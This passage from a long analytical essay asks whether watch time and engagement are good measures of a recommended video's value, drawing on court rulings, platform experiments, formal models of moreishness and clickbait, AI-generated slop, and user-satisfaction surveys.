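The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) relied on this test in an antitrust case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, had argued that Meta was letting its apps get worse, and cited surveys in which users asked for more posts from friends. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025, according to Lima-Strong's *Key Excerpts* (2025). He accepted that users said this, but wrote that "their actions tell a different story". When Facebook showed some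 people 20 percent more posts from friends and others 20 percent fewer, time spent hardly changed in either group.

The federal court was relying on revealed preference, and the friends test shows a weakness in that approach. If time spent stays level when friends' posts increase, it could mean that people don't care about the extra posts, but it could equally mean that they enjoyed the same half-hour more. Boasberg's reading assumes that time shows what people want, which is the point in dispute. The Reels result is better evidence, because fewer people left altogether. Even so, the court had to decide whether Meta held a monopoly, which didn't require knowing whether the extra time on Reels did anyone good.

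Netflix has run a fairer test, comparing a good recommender with a slightly better one. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), all Netflix employees at the time, studied 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made during the study. The second group watched 0.37 percent more hours. It also watched 1.3 percent more titles, counting those watched for at least half an hour (or to the end, if shorter) on the first day, and gave 0.57 percent more thumbs up.

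This is encouraging for defenders of engagement because hours and approval rose together. But the average title was no better than before. Subscribers gave a thumbs up to a slightly smaller share of the titles they played, though the balance of thumbs up to thumbs down did not change. Aridor and colleagues suggest this is probably because subscribers played titles they would otherwise have skipped and liked them a little less.

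Were those extra titles worth watching? In the paper's model, title $j$ has a true value $U_{ij}$ to viewer $i$, not watching has value 0, and a recommendation adds a bonus $b$ to the title's pull:

$$V_{ij} = U_{ij} + b \quad \text{if Netflix recommends title } j.$$

The viewer plays whatever has the highest $V$. Aridor and colleagues reason that people play a newly recommended title only if they prefer it to not watching. But under their equation, the viewer would play a title with $U = -0.2$ and $b = 0.5$, because the sum is above zero. If $b$ stands for the search effort that the recommendation saves, as they intend, the viewer has still gained. If part of $b$ is only the pull of a big picture at the top of the screen, the viewer may have spent the evening on something worse than not watching, yet Netflix would record the same hours in both cases.

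### Whose taste should decide?

A defender can accept all this and reply that somebody has to judge a video's value, and that it should be the viewer. Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choices for that person's own good. Mill argued against it in *On Liberty* (1859), partly on the ground that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Someone who unwinds with prank videos after a night shift doesn't have to justify that choice to a programmer.

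The argument has influenced platforms from the inside. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, reports that "hard-headed engineers" often say that people's engagement reveals their preferences and that judging quality is paternalistic. In 2016 critics attacked Facebook for letting staff help decide which topics counted as "trending", and the company then shut down many projects that relied on human judgement. By 2020 it was telling its News Feed engineers to avoid words such as "quality" and "trust" and speak only of users' preferences.

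Some evidence also suggests that platform staff misjudge what users want. Platforms have asked people about material the companies consider sensitive, such as nudity, bad language and fiercely partisan politics. According to Cunningham, they have often been disappointed to learn that people feel fairly positive about it. A company that says it demotes such posts for users' sake may only be applying its employees' own sense of what is proper.

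But deferring to viewers' choices requires choices that the platform did not shape. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document from 2021, taken from a court case, on a setting that let people hide the count of likes on posts. When the counts were visible by default, 0.72 percent of people hid them, but when the counts were hidden by default, 35 percent kept them hidden. These figures don't show how many people really want to hide likes. A recommender sets a similar default every time it puts one video first and starts playing it.

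A short-video platform learned how much its viewing records depended on its own earlier choices when it ran a campaign to encourage viewers to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the campaign, which used short clips of celebrities urging viewers to go to bed. The platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group. The group's late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and its total use by 2.18 percent, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

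Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some of these people very few videos about celebrities, so it had no evidence that they would watch them. The campaign provided that evidence, and the recommender then offered them more. One could call this a success, since people got videos they had wanted all along. But judging by time watched, one would have concluded before the campaign that they had little interest in celebrities. And the platform had started the campaign because it thought late-night viewing was bad for them.

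In the X experiment, some participants' choice of feed also conflicted with their usage. X shows people the ranked feed unless they change it, yet 24 percent of participants were using the chronological feed before the study, presumably because most of them had chosen it. When the researchers assigned some of these people to the ranked feed, 82 percent went on using X at least as much as before, compared with 77 percent of those kept on the chronological feed. Choosing a setting and using the site are both behaviour, so "follow what people do" cannot settle which to respect. Someone who cares about autonomy should probably respect the setting, since people are more likely to have thought about it.

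The anti-paternalist argument is a good reason for a platform to distrust its own taste. But it does not favour watch time over other signals, because a star rating or a press of the dismiss button also expresses the viewer's judgement. Nor does it cover videos that hurt other people, since Mill objected to interfering with people for their own good but allowed interference to prevent harm to others. YouTube itself does not always defer to viewers. Goodrow wrote that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, "but that doesn't mean we want to recommend" it.

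### Minutes from everyone, answers from a few

A platform can record how long people watch every video, but few people answer surveys, so a platform that prefers ratings has to predict most of them. At one platform in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the predicted answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real ones. Squaring that gives 0.04, so the predictions accounted for roughly 4 percent of the variation in people's answers.

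The answers themselves have faults. Participants found that changing a question's wording changed the replies, and that on five-point scales it was hard to get anything other than a four or a five. General satisfaction surveys can be worse still. Boasberg heard that Meta's scores went up when Mark Zuckerberg announced that he would give away much of his wealth, and that they differed widely between countries where the apps were identical. He compared them to asking people how they feel about Exxon Mobil in order to find out how good its oil is. (A question about a particular video, asked soon after someone has watched it, is less exposed to this problem.)

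More data only reduces random error, though. If people watch long videos for longer whatever they think of them, collecting a billion viewings won't remove that bias.

Watch time covers everyone, but it also gives more weight to people who watch more. Suppose one viewer watches for five hours a day and nine others watch for 20 minutes each. The heavy viewer contributes 300 minutes and the other nine contribute 180 in total. If a new recommender increases the heavy viewer's time by 10 percent and cuts everyone else's by 15 percent, total watch time rises by three minutes. The change therefore counts as an improvement by this measure, even though nine of the ten people are watching less. A survey that picks people at random gives each of the ten the same chance of being asked, even if not all of them reply.

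Practicality does justify using watch time as evidence. Several platforms already feed engagement records into the models that predict survey answers, which lets them use watch time without making it the goal. As long as those predictions are as weak as 0.2, a sensible engineer will also monitor raw watch time in case the model has gone wrong.

### Coming back

The defender's last argument accepts that all the mistakes described so far happen, but holds that they are corrected over time. A misleading title may get people to click, and a cliffhanger may keep them watching for ten minutes, but people who feel cheated will come back less. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Jonathan Stray, who helped organise the workshop, says that people who return to a product for months or years are getting something out of it. Returning is also a more deliberate act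 than letting the next video play. Cunningham writes that company leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it.

Older evidence from Facebook suggests that the correction can work. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality filters. The most important filters were those against clickbait and "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues take the first result from leaked company documents and the second from a 2023 book by Horwitz, so outsiders can't check how large the later drop was or when it began.

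The other test is YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos. Watch time fell at first, but within three months the loss had become a gain, according to Goodrow, who is quoted in a book by Doerr. In his 2021 post for YouTube, Goodrow put the gain at 0.5 percent over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on such videos. Neither account includes the underlying data, but the pattern matches Facebook's. In both cases staff had judged some material to be poor, and in the long run users' own behaviour supported that judgment, which also partly answers the charge of paternalism.

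This result is awkward for anyone defending watch time as platforms actually use it. Launch tests typically run for one or two weeks, and at two weeks both of these tests would probably have favoured the clickbait and the tabloids. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for over four years, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept a loss now for a gain in two years, when nobody knows what will be good in two years. If long-run results justify following viewers' behaviour, a platform has to wait for those results.

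The most serious objection to treating retention as a sign of value is that people return out of habit. They also stay on some services only because everyone they know is there. Instagram's 5 percent fall in the number of people quitting would be expected if Reels made the app better, but also if it made the app harder to stop using. Netflix has slightly stronger evidence because its subscribers pay for the service as well as spending time on it, though subscriptions renew automatically unless someone cancels.

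Retention also serves the company, whether or not it serves the viewer. Boasberg noted that Reels carries fewer advertisements than the rest of Meta's apps and was reducing the company's revenue in the short term, which he took as a sign that Meta was giving people what they wanted. But TikTok had been drawing users away, and keeping them was worth a temporary loss of revenue. The company's interest can also differ from the viewer's. Cunningham reports that retention often falls when platforms demote abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics, so a company that followed retention alone would stop demoting them.

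Some faults never drive viewers away because viewers don't discover them. Cunningham compares this to apples: if people could choose them only by their looks, growers would supply beautiful apples with no taste. In his simple model of news, honest publishers pick their most enticing headline from the true ones, while dishonest publishers pick from all possible headlines, so the most enticing headlines are false more often than average. Readers grow warier of exciting stories but can't always tell which are false, so some false stories remain profitable. Someone who clicks on a boxing match and finds a man talking in his living room knows within a minute that it isn't what they wanted, but someone who watches a speaker make confident, mistaken claims about vaccines may feel well informed and come back the next day for more.

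## How can watching go up while value goes down?

A recommender can raise watch time by finding people better videos. It can also do so by choosing videos that are longer or take longer to get to the point, or by making it harder to stop watching. A platform that measures only watch time can't tell which of these it has done.

### Longer videos collect more minutes

A viewer who gives up on a ten-minute video after one minute adds twice as much watch time as one who watches a 30-second clip to the end. Ranking by minutes therefore favours the video that the viewer abandoned, an effect called length bias.

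Dividing the minutes watched by the length of the video favors short clips, because people finish them more easily, whatever they think of them. It would give a finished clip 100 percent and a video abandoned a tenth of the way through 10 percent. But a ten-minute documentary would get only 80 percent from a viewer who watched eight minutes and got a lot out of them, while a six-second clip would get 100 percent from anyone who let it play out.

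Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, describe how Google tried to remove length bias from YouTube Shorts. Their model predicts each response, such as watching, liking or disliking, in two parts:

$$\text{prediction} = \text{baseline} + \text{advantage}.$$

The baseline uses only the video's length, the viewer's general habits and the circumstances of the session. The advantage can use everything the system knows about the viewer and the video, but it is trained to predict only what the baseline doesn't explain. Roughly speaking, if a viewer normally watches 40 seconds of a one-minute clip, watching 40 seconds of this one is no sign that they liked it. The system then ranks videos using what the model has learned from the advantage.

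With this correction, the score for watching stayed about the same for short and long clips, while predicted watch time rose with length. In a 14-day controlled experiment, the new model raised what Google calls its primary viewer enjoyment metric by 2.67 percent and left the guardrails unchanged. That is a big gain for a mature recommender, although Chang and colleagues don't say how Google calculates the metric.

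They also compared clips that people had liked with clips that people had disliked. After the model adjusted for length, the two groups had nearly the same watching score. Only a separate score, which the model learned from signals such as likes, dislikes and surveys, clearly distinguished them. A platform with only the watching score would therefore have struggled to tell clips people enjoyed from clips that annoyed them. The comparison probably understates what watching can reveal, because it covers only the minority of viewers who press either button, and they have usually seen enough to form an opinion.

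If one-minute clips really are better than ten-second clips on average, the baseline includes that difference too, so the correction removes a true signal of quality along with the false one.

### The twenty-minute tutorial

As Chang and colleagues point out, a short watch can mean that the viewer disliked the video, was looking for something else, or was quickly satisfied. Suppose someone has a dripping tap. A clear video explains the repair in two minutes, and a muddled one takes twenty. If the repair is worth 30 units to the viewer and each minute of their time is worth 1, the clear video leaves them 28 units better off and the muddled one only 10, but the muddled one is watched for ten times as long.

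Watching all of the muddled video is sensible if it is the only one on offer, because a value of 10 is better than leaving the tap dripping. A viewer who knew about both videos would pick the short one, but people can't easily tell which explanation is clear before watching, and the recommender determines which one they see first.

Correcting for length helps only partly. If people watch both tutorials to the end, the two might get the same corrected score. Return visits don't distinguish them either, because both videos help the viewer and give them a reason to come back the next time something breaks.

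### One more video

The tap owner stops watching when the tap is fixed, but people watching for entertainment often have no such stopping point and may continue after they would rather have stopped. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modeled this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They assume that the platform wants its users to be happy but can observe only what they do, so the problem in the model doesn't come from greed. They thanked YouTube's Cristos Goodrow, among others, for comments.

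Their everyday example is a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping somebody would take it away.

In the model, each viewer has a reflective self, which thinks ahead, and an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen. Four numbers describe a visit:

- $v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
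- $W$ is what the viewer would have got from spending the same time elsewhere.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- $p$ is the chance that an item sets off the impulse to continue, so that the viewer goes on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

A visit has two phases. In the first, the viewer watches items that the reflective self wants. If $q$ is 0.8, there is a one-in-five chance after each item that the reflective self has had enough, so this phase lasts five items on average. In general, it lasts an average of $1/(1-q)$ items, and each item leaves the viewer better off by $v - W$.

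Then the reflective self has had enough, but it can leave only when an item fails to set off the impulse. If the last item it wanted wasn't moreish, the viewer leaves at once. Otherwise the viewer watches another item and faces the same chance again. On average this adds $p/(1-p)$ items, each of which gives the reflective self nothing and costs it $W$. The expected length $T$ of a visit and its expected utility $S$ are therefore

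$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing how visits tend to go. If the expected utility is negative, the viewer stays away, and both watch time and utility are zero.

Let $v = 2$ and $W = 1$, so that an item the viewer still wants is worth twice as much as the time it takes.

| Situation | $q$ | $p$ | Expected items watched | Expected utility |
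|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Videos hold the reflective self's interest for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Videos set off the impulse to continue | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| The most impulse this viewer will accept | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly more than that | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who tests either change sees visits grow from five items to nine, so visit length can't distinguish the two changes. But the viewer gains 4 in value with the more interesting videos and loses 4 with the more moreish ones.

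If the engineer keeps making the videos more moreish for as long as visits get longer, visits will be longest exactly when the viewer gets no value from them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds whenever moreishness is the only thing that changes. If the videos become any more moreish, the viewer quits "cold turkey". This looks baffling to the platform, because the viewer's visits were at their longest just before that.

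In the third row of the table, the length of an individual visit is no evidence of how much the viewer gained from it. When $p$ equals $q$ and $v$ is exactly twice $W$, a visit of two items and a visit of thirty both have an expected utility of 1, because a longer visit contains more of both wanted and unwanted items. When $p$ is zero, by contrast, each extra item means the viewer gained 1 more. If $p$ is greater than $q$, longer visits are worse beyond a certain length. A platform could look for this pattern by asking people about visits of different lengths.

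The model also shows a limit to the argument that retention corrects the errors of watch time. Viewers who expect to gain 1 return just as those who expect to gain 9 do, because either gain is better than staying away. Retention drops only when the expected gain falls to zero, which happens soonest for people with better things to do. If $W$ is 1.2 instead of 1, the viewer with the moreish feed expects to lose 0.8 and stays away, while the viewer with the more interesting feed still expects to gain 7.2. Longer visits by fewer people are therefore a warning sign, which Kleinberg and colleagues suggest platforms look for.

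The videos that are hardest to leave may also be the most fun, so moreishness isn't always bad for the viewer. Suppose each item's value rises with its moreishness, so that $v = 2 + p$, with $q$ still at 0.8. As moreishness increases, the viewer's utility first climbs from 5 to a peak of about 6.5, when a visit lasts just over six items. Visits then keep getting longer while utility falls, reaching zero at about 14.5 items. An engineer who stopped increasing moreishness at the peak would leave the viewer better off, but couldn't tell from visit lengths where that peak was.

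The mix of videos also matters. In the model, a feed that draws at random from several kinds of video behaves like a feed of one kind with their average values of $v$, $q$ and $p$. Suppose every item in a feed has a moreishness of 0.8, and half are replaced with items that have none. The average falls to 0.4, and the number of unwanted items the viewer watches per visit falls by five sixths, from 4 to about 0.7.

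Design choices change $p$ too. Automatic play raises it, because the viewer no longer has to do anything to continue, while a reminder to take a break lowers it. On pages where people choose the next video themselves, each thumbnail can set off the impulse. If each has a 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent with five thumbnails and 88 percent with twenty. More thumbnails also give the reflective self a better choice, so the viewer is best served by more than one. But the number that maximises watching is usually higher than the number best for the viewer, though Kleinberg and colleagues found exceptions.

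Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a platform can safely follow engagement when nothing on it is very moreish and everything has roughly equal value per item. The tap tutorials fail the second condition. If we treat each minute as an item, the clear tutorial has $v = 15$ and $q = 0.5$ in the model, and the muddled one has $v = 1.5$ and $q = 0.95$. The muddled tutorial holds viewers for longer, with no impulse involved. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, following engagement can go wrong only if the most engaging videos are more moreish than the best ones or hold the viewer for longer at a lower value per item.

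People tell researchers that they regret some of the time they spend on platforms like YouTube, which fits the second phase of a visit. But Kleinberg and colleagues did not estimate $p$ for any real service, so their model explains how long visits could be bad for people, but not how often they are. They also define the viewer's real wishes as those of the reflective self. Someone who thinks an impulsive evening can be a good one will reject that definition.

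Two of the model's simplifications probably make it too optimistic. First, it assumes that people correctly foresee how a visit will go. A viewer who always believes they will watch only one video tonight may keep returning even though the visits leave them worse off, instead of quitting cold turkey. Second, the model leaves out habit, though watching every night may make the next night's videos harder to resist.

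### Tastes the recommender never tries

A viewer with perfect self-control can still lose out if the recommender never discovers what they love. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows two items at each visit. Popular items have moderate value for everyone. Niche items have low value for most people and very high value for a few enthusiasts, and the platform doesn't know in advance who the enthusiasts are. A viewer's taste also varies randomly from item to item. The viewer picks the better of the two items or neither, and picking either one counts as engagement.

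If a popular item has an average value of 1 and one viewer in ten is an enthusiast, the paper's formulas give the following results for a single visit.

| What the platform shows | Chance that an ordinary viewer watches | Chance that an enthusiast watches | Average chance | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular items | 84% | 84% | 84% | 1.86 |
| One popular, one niche | 76% | Almost 100% | 78% | 2.17 |

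Showing the niche item lowers engagement but raises utility. The enthusiasts' utility rises from 1.86 to about 9, but their chance of watching something can rise only from 84 percent to 100. Counting who watched shows whether people wanted a video, but not how much they wanted it.

A platform that looks ahead might still try the niche item, because once it finds an enthusiast, that person will watch more reliably. If one viewer in ten is an enthusiast, the platform would recover the lost engagement by about the sixth visit, but with one in a thousand it would take far longer. Besbes and colleagues prove that, however patient the platform is, if enthusiasts are rare enough, it maximises engagement by never showing the niche item to anyone. The platform then never finds out who the enthusiasts are, and its records make it look as if everyone likes popular videos.

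They propose starting with one niche item and one popular item. After every visit, the platform updates its estimate of the chance that the viewer is an enthusiast, and it switches to two popular items once the estimate drops below its starting value. Most ordinary viewers skip the niche item on their first visit and see only popular items from the second, so the loss from the experiment is very small.

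The remedy's effect depends on how much the platform values later visits. If it counts only the present visit, the remedy lowers engagement by 10.6 percent and raises utility by 29.3 percent. If it values each visit at 99 percent of the one before, engagement falls by 0.12 percent and utility rises by 53.4 percent. These figures are for the limiting case in which enthusiasts are extremely rare.

The size of the gain depends partly on an assumption. Besbes and colleagues assume that enthusiasts value a niche item more when there are fewer of them. An enthusiast values the item at 9 if one viewer in ten is an enthusiast, and at 99 if one in a hundred is. Real enthusiasts may value it less. When Besbes and colleagues tried other distributions of taste, engagement and utility conflicted only where the enthusiasm was concentrated in few enough people. Minutes watched would also capture more than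 a simple count, since enthusiasts presumably watch for longer, but a viewer can't spend more than ten minutes watching a ten-minute video without replaying it.

The loss of engagement is the more robust result, and it is small because anyone who wants the popular item can still watch it. The bedtime campaign that Luo and colleagues studied did something similar by accident when it revealed a taste for celebrity clips that had not been tested.

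### What creators make in response

Ranking by watch time can also change the videos themselves, because creators can see what a platform rewards and make more of it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A long watch was decent evidence that a video had held someone's interest when nobody was ranking by watch time, but once a creator's income depends on it, a long watch may only mean that the creator saved the answer promised in the title for the end.

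Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a contest. Each creator makes one video and chooses how much quality $x$ to put into it and how many tricks $y$, such as sensational titles or moreish editing. In the simplest version,

$$\text{engagement} = x + y, \qquad \text{cost} = x + \gamma y, \qquad \text{utility} = x - \frac{y}{t} + a.$$

Tricks take less effort than quality, so $\gamma$ is less than 1. The viewer's tolerance for tricks is $t$, and $a$ is the value to them of a video made with no effort. The platform shows each viewer the most engaging video they would be willing to watch, and having a video shown is worth 1 to its creator.

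Take two creators, free tricks ($\gamma = 0$), and viewers who all have $t = 1$ and $a = 1$. Each creator adds tricks until the viewer is on the point of leaving, because one who stopped sooner would lose to a rival who didn't. The results depend on how the platform ranks:

| Ranking | Average quality of the video watched | Average tricks | Viewer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
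| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By quality, if the platform could observe it | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

Under random recommendations, creators have no reason to put effort into either quality or tricks, so viewers get plain videos worth 1. Ranking by engagement makes creators compete, which raises quality, but the tricks cancel out both that gain and the original 1, leaving viewers with nothing. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if viewers are all alike and an effortless video has some value to them, ranking by engagement always leaves them worse off than random recommendations. If an effortless video has no value, viewers get nothing under either system.

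Engagement ranking can do better than random recommendations when viewers differ. Immorlica and colleagues constructed cases with two kinds of viewer in a version of the model based on watch time, with span and moreishness in place of quality and tricks. Engagement ranking beat random recommendations in cases where the two kinds had fairly similar tolerance for tricks, and did worse in cases where their tolerance was far apart. A plausible reason is that a video has to stay bearable for the less tolerant viewers to attract both groups, so the more tolerant viewers get more value from it than they need to keep watching. When the groups are far apart, creators stop trying to please both.

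Surprisingly, the model also implies that a platform can lower quality by making tricks harder. If tricks take no effort, creators put all their effort into quality. If tricks take half as much effort as quality, creators still need them to compete, which leaves less effort for quality. In the example above, the highest quality worth producing then drops from 1 to one third. Immorlica and colleagues take this as an argument for publishing ranking formulas, since creators wouldn't have to waste effort on working them out. That conclusion assumes that tricks still work, so it doesn't apply to a platform that stops rewarding them.

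Ranking by engagement doesn't always maximize engagement, either. When viewers' tolerance varies widely, each creator aims at a small group and has little to gain, so they invest little. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case like this in which ranking by quality would have produced more engagement in the end. An A/B test is unlikely to reveal this, because creators respond to what the platform rewards overall rather than to what a few test users see.

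If viewers put up with tricks only in videos that are otherwise good, then tricks and quality should appear together. Immorlica and colleagues tested this prediction in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, using the anger that readers saw in a tweet as the measure of tricks and its number of favourites as the measure of quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak evidence for a claim about video, since the data are mostly text and people may have marked angry tweets as favourites because of the anger in them.

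Real viewers, unlike viewers in the model, also can't judge a video's quality and tricks before watching it. A channel that disappoints its subscribers will damage its reputation and find it harder to get them to click on its later videos. This should restrain tricks more than it does in the model, at least among creators who plan to stay on the platform.

### Videos made for the feed

Generative AI weakens that restraint because someone who can make a video in minutes has little invested in any one channel. It also breaks the model's assumption that each creator makes a single video.

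YouTube gives creators good reason to care about how long people watch, because it shares part of its subscription revenue among them according to members' watch time and views.

 

When it announced its changes for 2027, YouTube also said that it would divide Shorts revenue in a way that rewards creators who "drive conversation and engagement". According to The Next Web's *YouTube view counts will rise on 24 August*, the company has doubled the entry requirements for its Partner Programme, which pays creators a share of advertising money. Newcomers now need either 8,000 hours of qualifying watch time within twelve months or 20 million qualifying Shorts views within about three months. A creator whose viewers stay for ten minutes reaches 8,000 hours (480,000 minutes) with 48,000 viewings. One who explains everything in two minutes needs 240,000, so the maker of the clear tap tutorial has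 a reason to pad it.

Small changes to how a view is defined can shift these incentives. Since 24 August 2026, YouTube has counted a view from the first frame, so people who leave immediately now add to the public total. One creator argued that this makes clickbait easier, The Next Web reported. The effect on creators' income should be limited, because YouTube (2026) still pays only for what it now calls engaged views, in which someone clicks to watch or stays past the opening seconds.

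The same incentives drive people who mass-produce AI videos, usually called AI slop. Jason Koebler, a co-founder of the technology site 404 Media, told NPR (2025) that the whole point is "to hit the algorithm in some way" and collect likes, comments and shares. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* describes a feedback loop in which users like or share such a video, and the recommender treats this as interest and offers them more.

 

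*Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) points out that the large platforms also pay for slop through their creator programmes while building their own AI video tools.

The most widely quoted figures come from Kapwing, which sells AI video tools. The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* reports that Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and looked at the first 500 Shorts it received. AI had generated 21 percent of them, and 33 percent were "brainrot", Kapwing's category for pointless, repetitive clips that grab attention. *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that 59 percent of the videos in a similar test on TikTok were AI slop.

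Kapwing also examined 15,000 trending channels and found 278 that published nothing but slop. Together they had 63 billion views and earned an estimated $117 million a year from advertising, as Search Engine Journal reports. That averages about $420,000 per channel, though a few large channels probably earn most of the money. One Indian channel about an animated monkey had 2.07 billion views.

These numbers show that such videos can be recommended on a large scale, but they are weaker evidence that viewers are worse off. The test used a new account, so it doesn't show what YouTube recommends to people with a viewing history. Kapwing's definition of slop includes low quality and the aim of farming views, so its own staff had to judge both quality and intent. Some of the audience may also be fake. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) notes that four of the ten most-subscribed YouTube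 channels used AI material in every video in May 2025, but that some showed signs of artificially inflated growth.

Some makers reject the description. Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a 21-year-old computer science student in the Philippines, makes one or two AI clips of kittens a day. He told NPR that the work is creative and fun. If his viewers enjoy the clips as much as he does, recommending them serves those viewers well.

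YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, wrote in a letter quoted by Tubefilter (2026) that the company had learned "not to impose any preconceived notions" on creators, and that once-strange genres, such as videos of other people playing video games, had become hits. But in the same passage he promised to reduce the spread of low-quality AI content, using the systems YouTube had built against spam and clickbait. If watch time were a reliable measure of quality, YouTube would not need those systems, because ranking by watch time would already push poor videos down.

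In January 2026 YouTube removed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views, according to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026). *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則* (TechNews, 2026) reports that YouTube tightened its payment rules in July, so channels that upload large amounts of repetitive or emotionally manipulative video can no longer earn advertising money from those videos.

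YouTube is also testing a survey in which viewers rate, on a five-point scale, how much a video seems like AI slop. Creators who make their videos by hand but have never shown their faces on camera say the clean-up is hurting their channels too, Constantin writes, because the recommender now favours hosts who appear on screen.

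## Are people satisfied with what engagement ranking shows them?

For years, platforms and outside researchers have asked people what they think of recommended content, as YouTube did in its slop survey, and economists have paid people to stay off the platforms. The results support engagement as a proxy for quality more than its critics might expect, since people tend to engage more with what they say they like. But engagement and stated preferences differ for political posts, for the few videos that people strongly object to, and, in one large experiment, for about a third of the time people spent.

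### Asking while the clip is playing

Kuaishou asks some viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears at the bottom of the screen, and they can tap Satisfied, Dissatisfied or Uncertain without leaving the clip. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, compared the answers with the same viewers' behavior. Viewers engaged more than they did on average with clips they marked Satisfied, and less with clips they marked Dissatisfied.

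This is probably the most direct evidence from a video platform in favour of engagement, though the sample is odd. The question appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half the clip, so it misses everyone who swiped away immediately. Kuaishou shows it on about 0.5 percent of views, and fewer than 2 percent of those viewers respond. That leaves fewer than one answer per 10,000 views, perhaps from people who were unusually pleased or annoyed. Li and colleagues made the comparison to validate the questionnaire, and took its agreement with engagement as a sign that it worked. Someone who already doubts engagement can conclude only that the two measures overlap.

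Watch time and satisfaction overlap much less for videos that people reject outright. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) studied a month of Kuaishou records from spring 2022, limited to the 7,601 people who had pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" at least once. The distribution of how much of each clip these people watched was the same for flagged clips as for the rest. In both groups, many views ended almost immediately and many others ran to the end.

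Some people saw a clip twice and flagged it only the second time. They watched for an average of 10.7 seconds on that second viewing, compared with 10.5 seconds for people who never flagged the clip. A recommender that used only watch time would have treated the two groups alike.

The buttons may partly explain this. They take several taps to reach, and the most common clips last 7 to 12 seconds, so most of a clip could easily play while a viewer who hated it looked for the menu. De Toni and colleagues suggest that people may also look more closely at something before they report it. They propose treating a very short watch as an early sign of an unwanted video, but this doesn't fit well with their own result, because people also skipped many videos they didn't flag.

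Flags are also rare. Sixty percent of these users flagged fewer than one video in a thousand, and the study excluded the roughly 71 percent of users who flagged nothing all month. The two Kuaishou studies are therefore compatible, because engagement can track people's ordinary likes and dislikes fairly well and still miss the rare video that someone never wants to see again. Chang and colleagues also cite work in which survey answers revealed interest that watch time, likes and shares had missed.

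### Ten ranked tweets and ten recent ones

Kuaishou has also used its questionnaire to change what people see. When Li and colleagues trained the ranking on the answers as well as on behaviour, measures of user satisfaction rose in large controlled experiments, which suggests that ranking on behaviour alone had left room for improvement. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2023) is the best-known study in which people rated an engagement-ranked feed against a different one, but it covers Twitter, so it mostly concerns text, not video. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any data.

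In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online crowd-working site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and hid the tweets while collecting them. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

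People rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than recent ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers vary), but rated ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than recent political ones. If the ratings followed a bell curve, people would rate a ranked tweet above a recent one about 52 times in 100 overall, but only about 45 times in 100 for political tweets.

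The political tweets that Twitter's ranking picked were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across the whole study, the ranked tweets expressed more hostility to the other political side, and readers felt worse about that side after reading them. Readers also reported feeling happier, angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall, because a platform wants people to come back.

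Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed makes people spend more time on the site, yet people said they wanted its tweets only a little more overall than the newest ones. A defender of engagement could fairly reply that the only possible answers were yes, no or indifferent, so a tweet somebody loved counted for no more than one they would mildly like to see.

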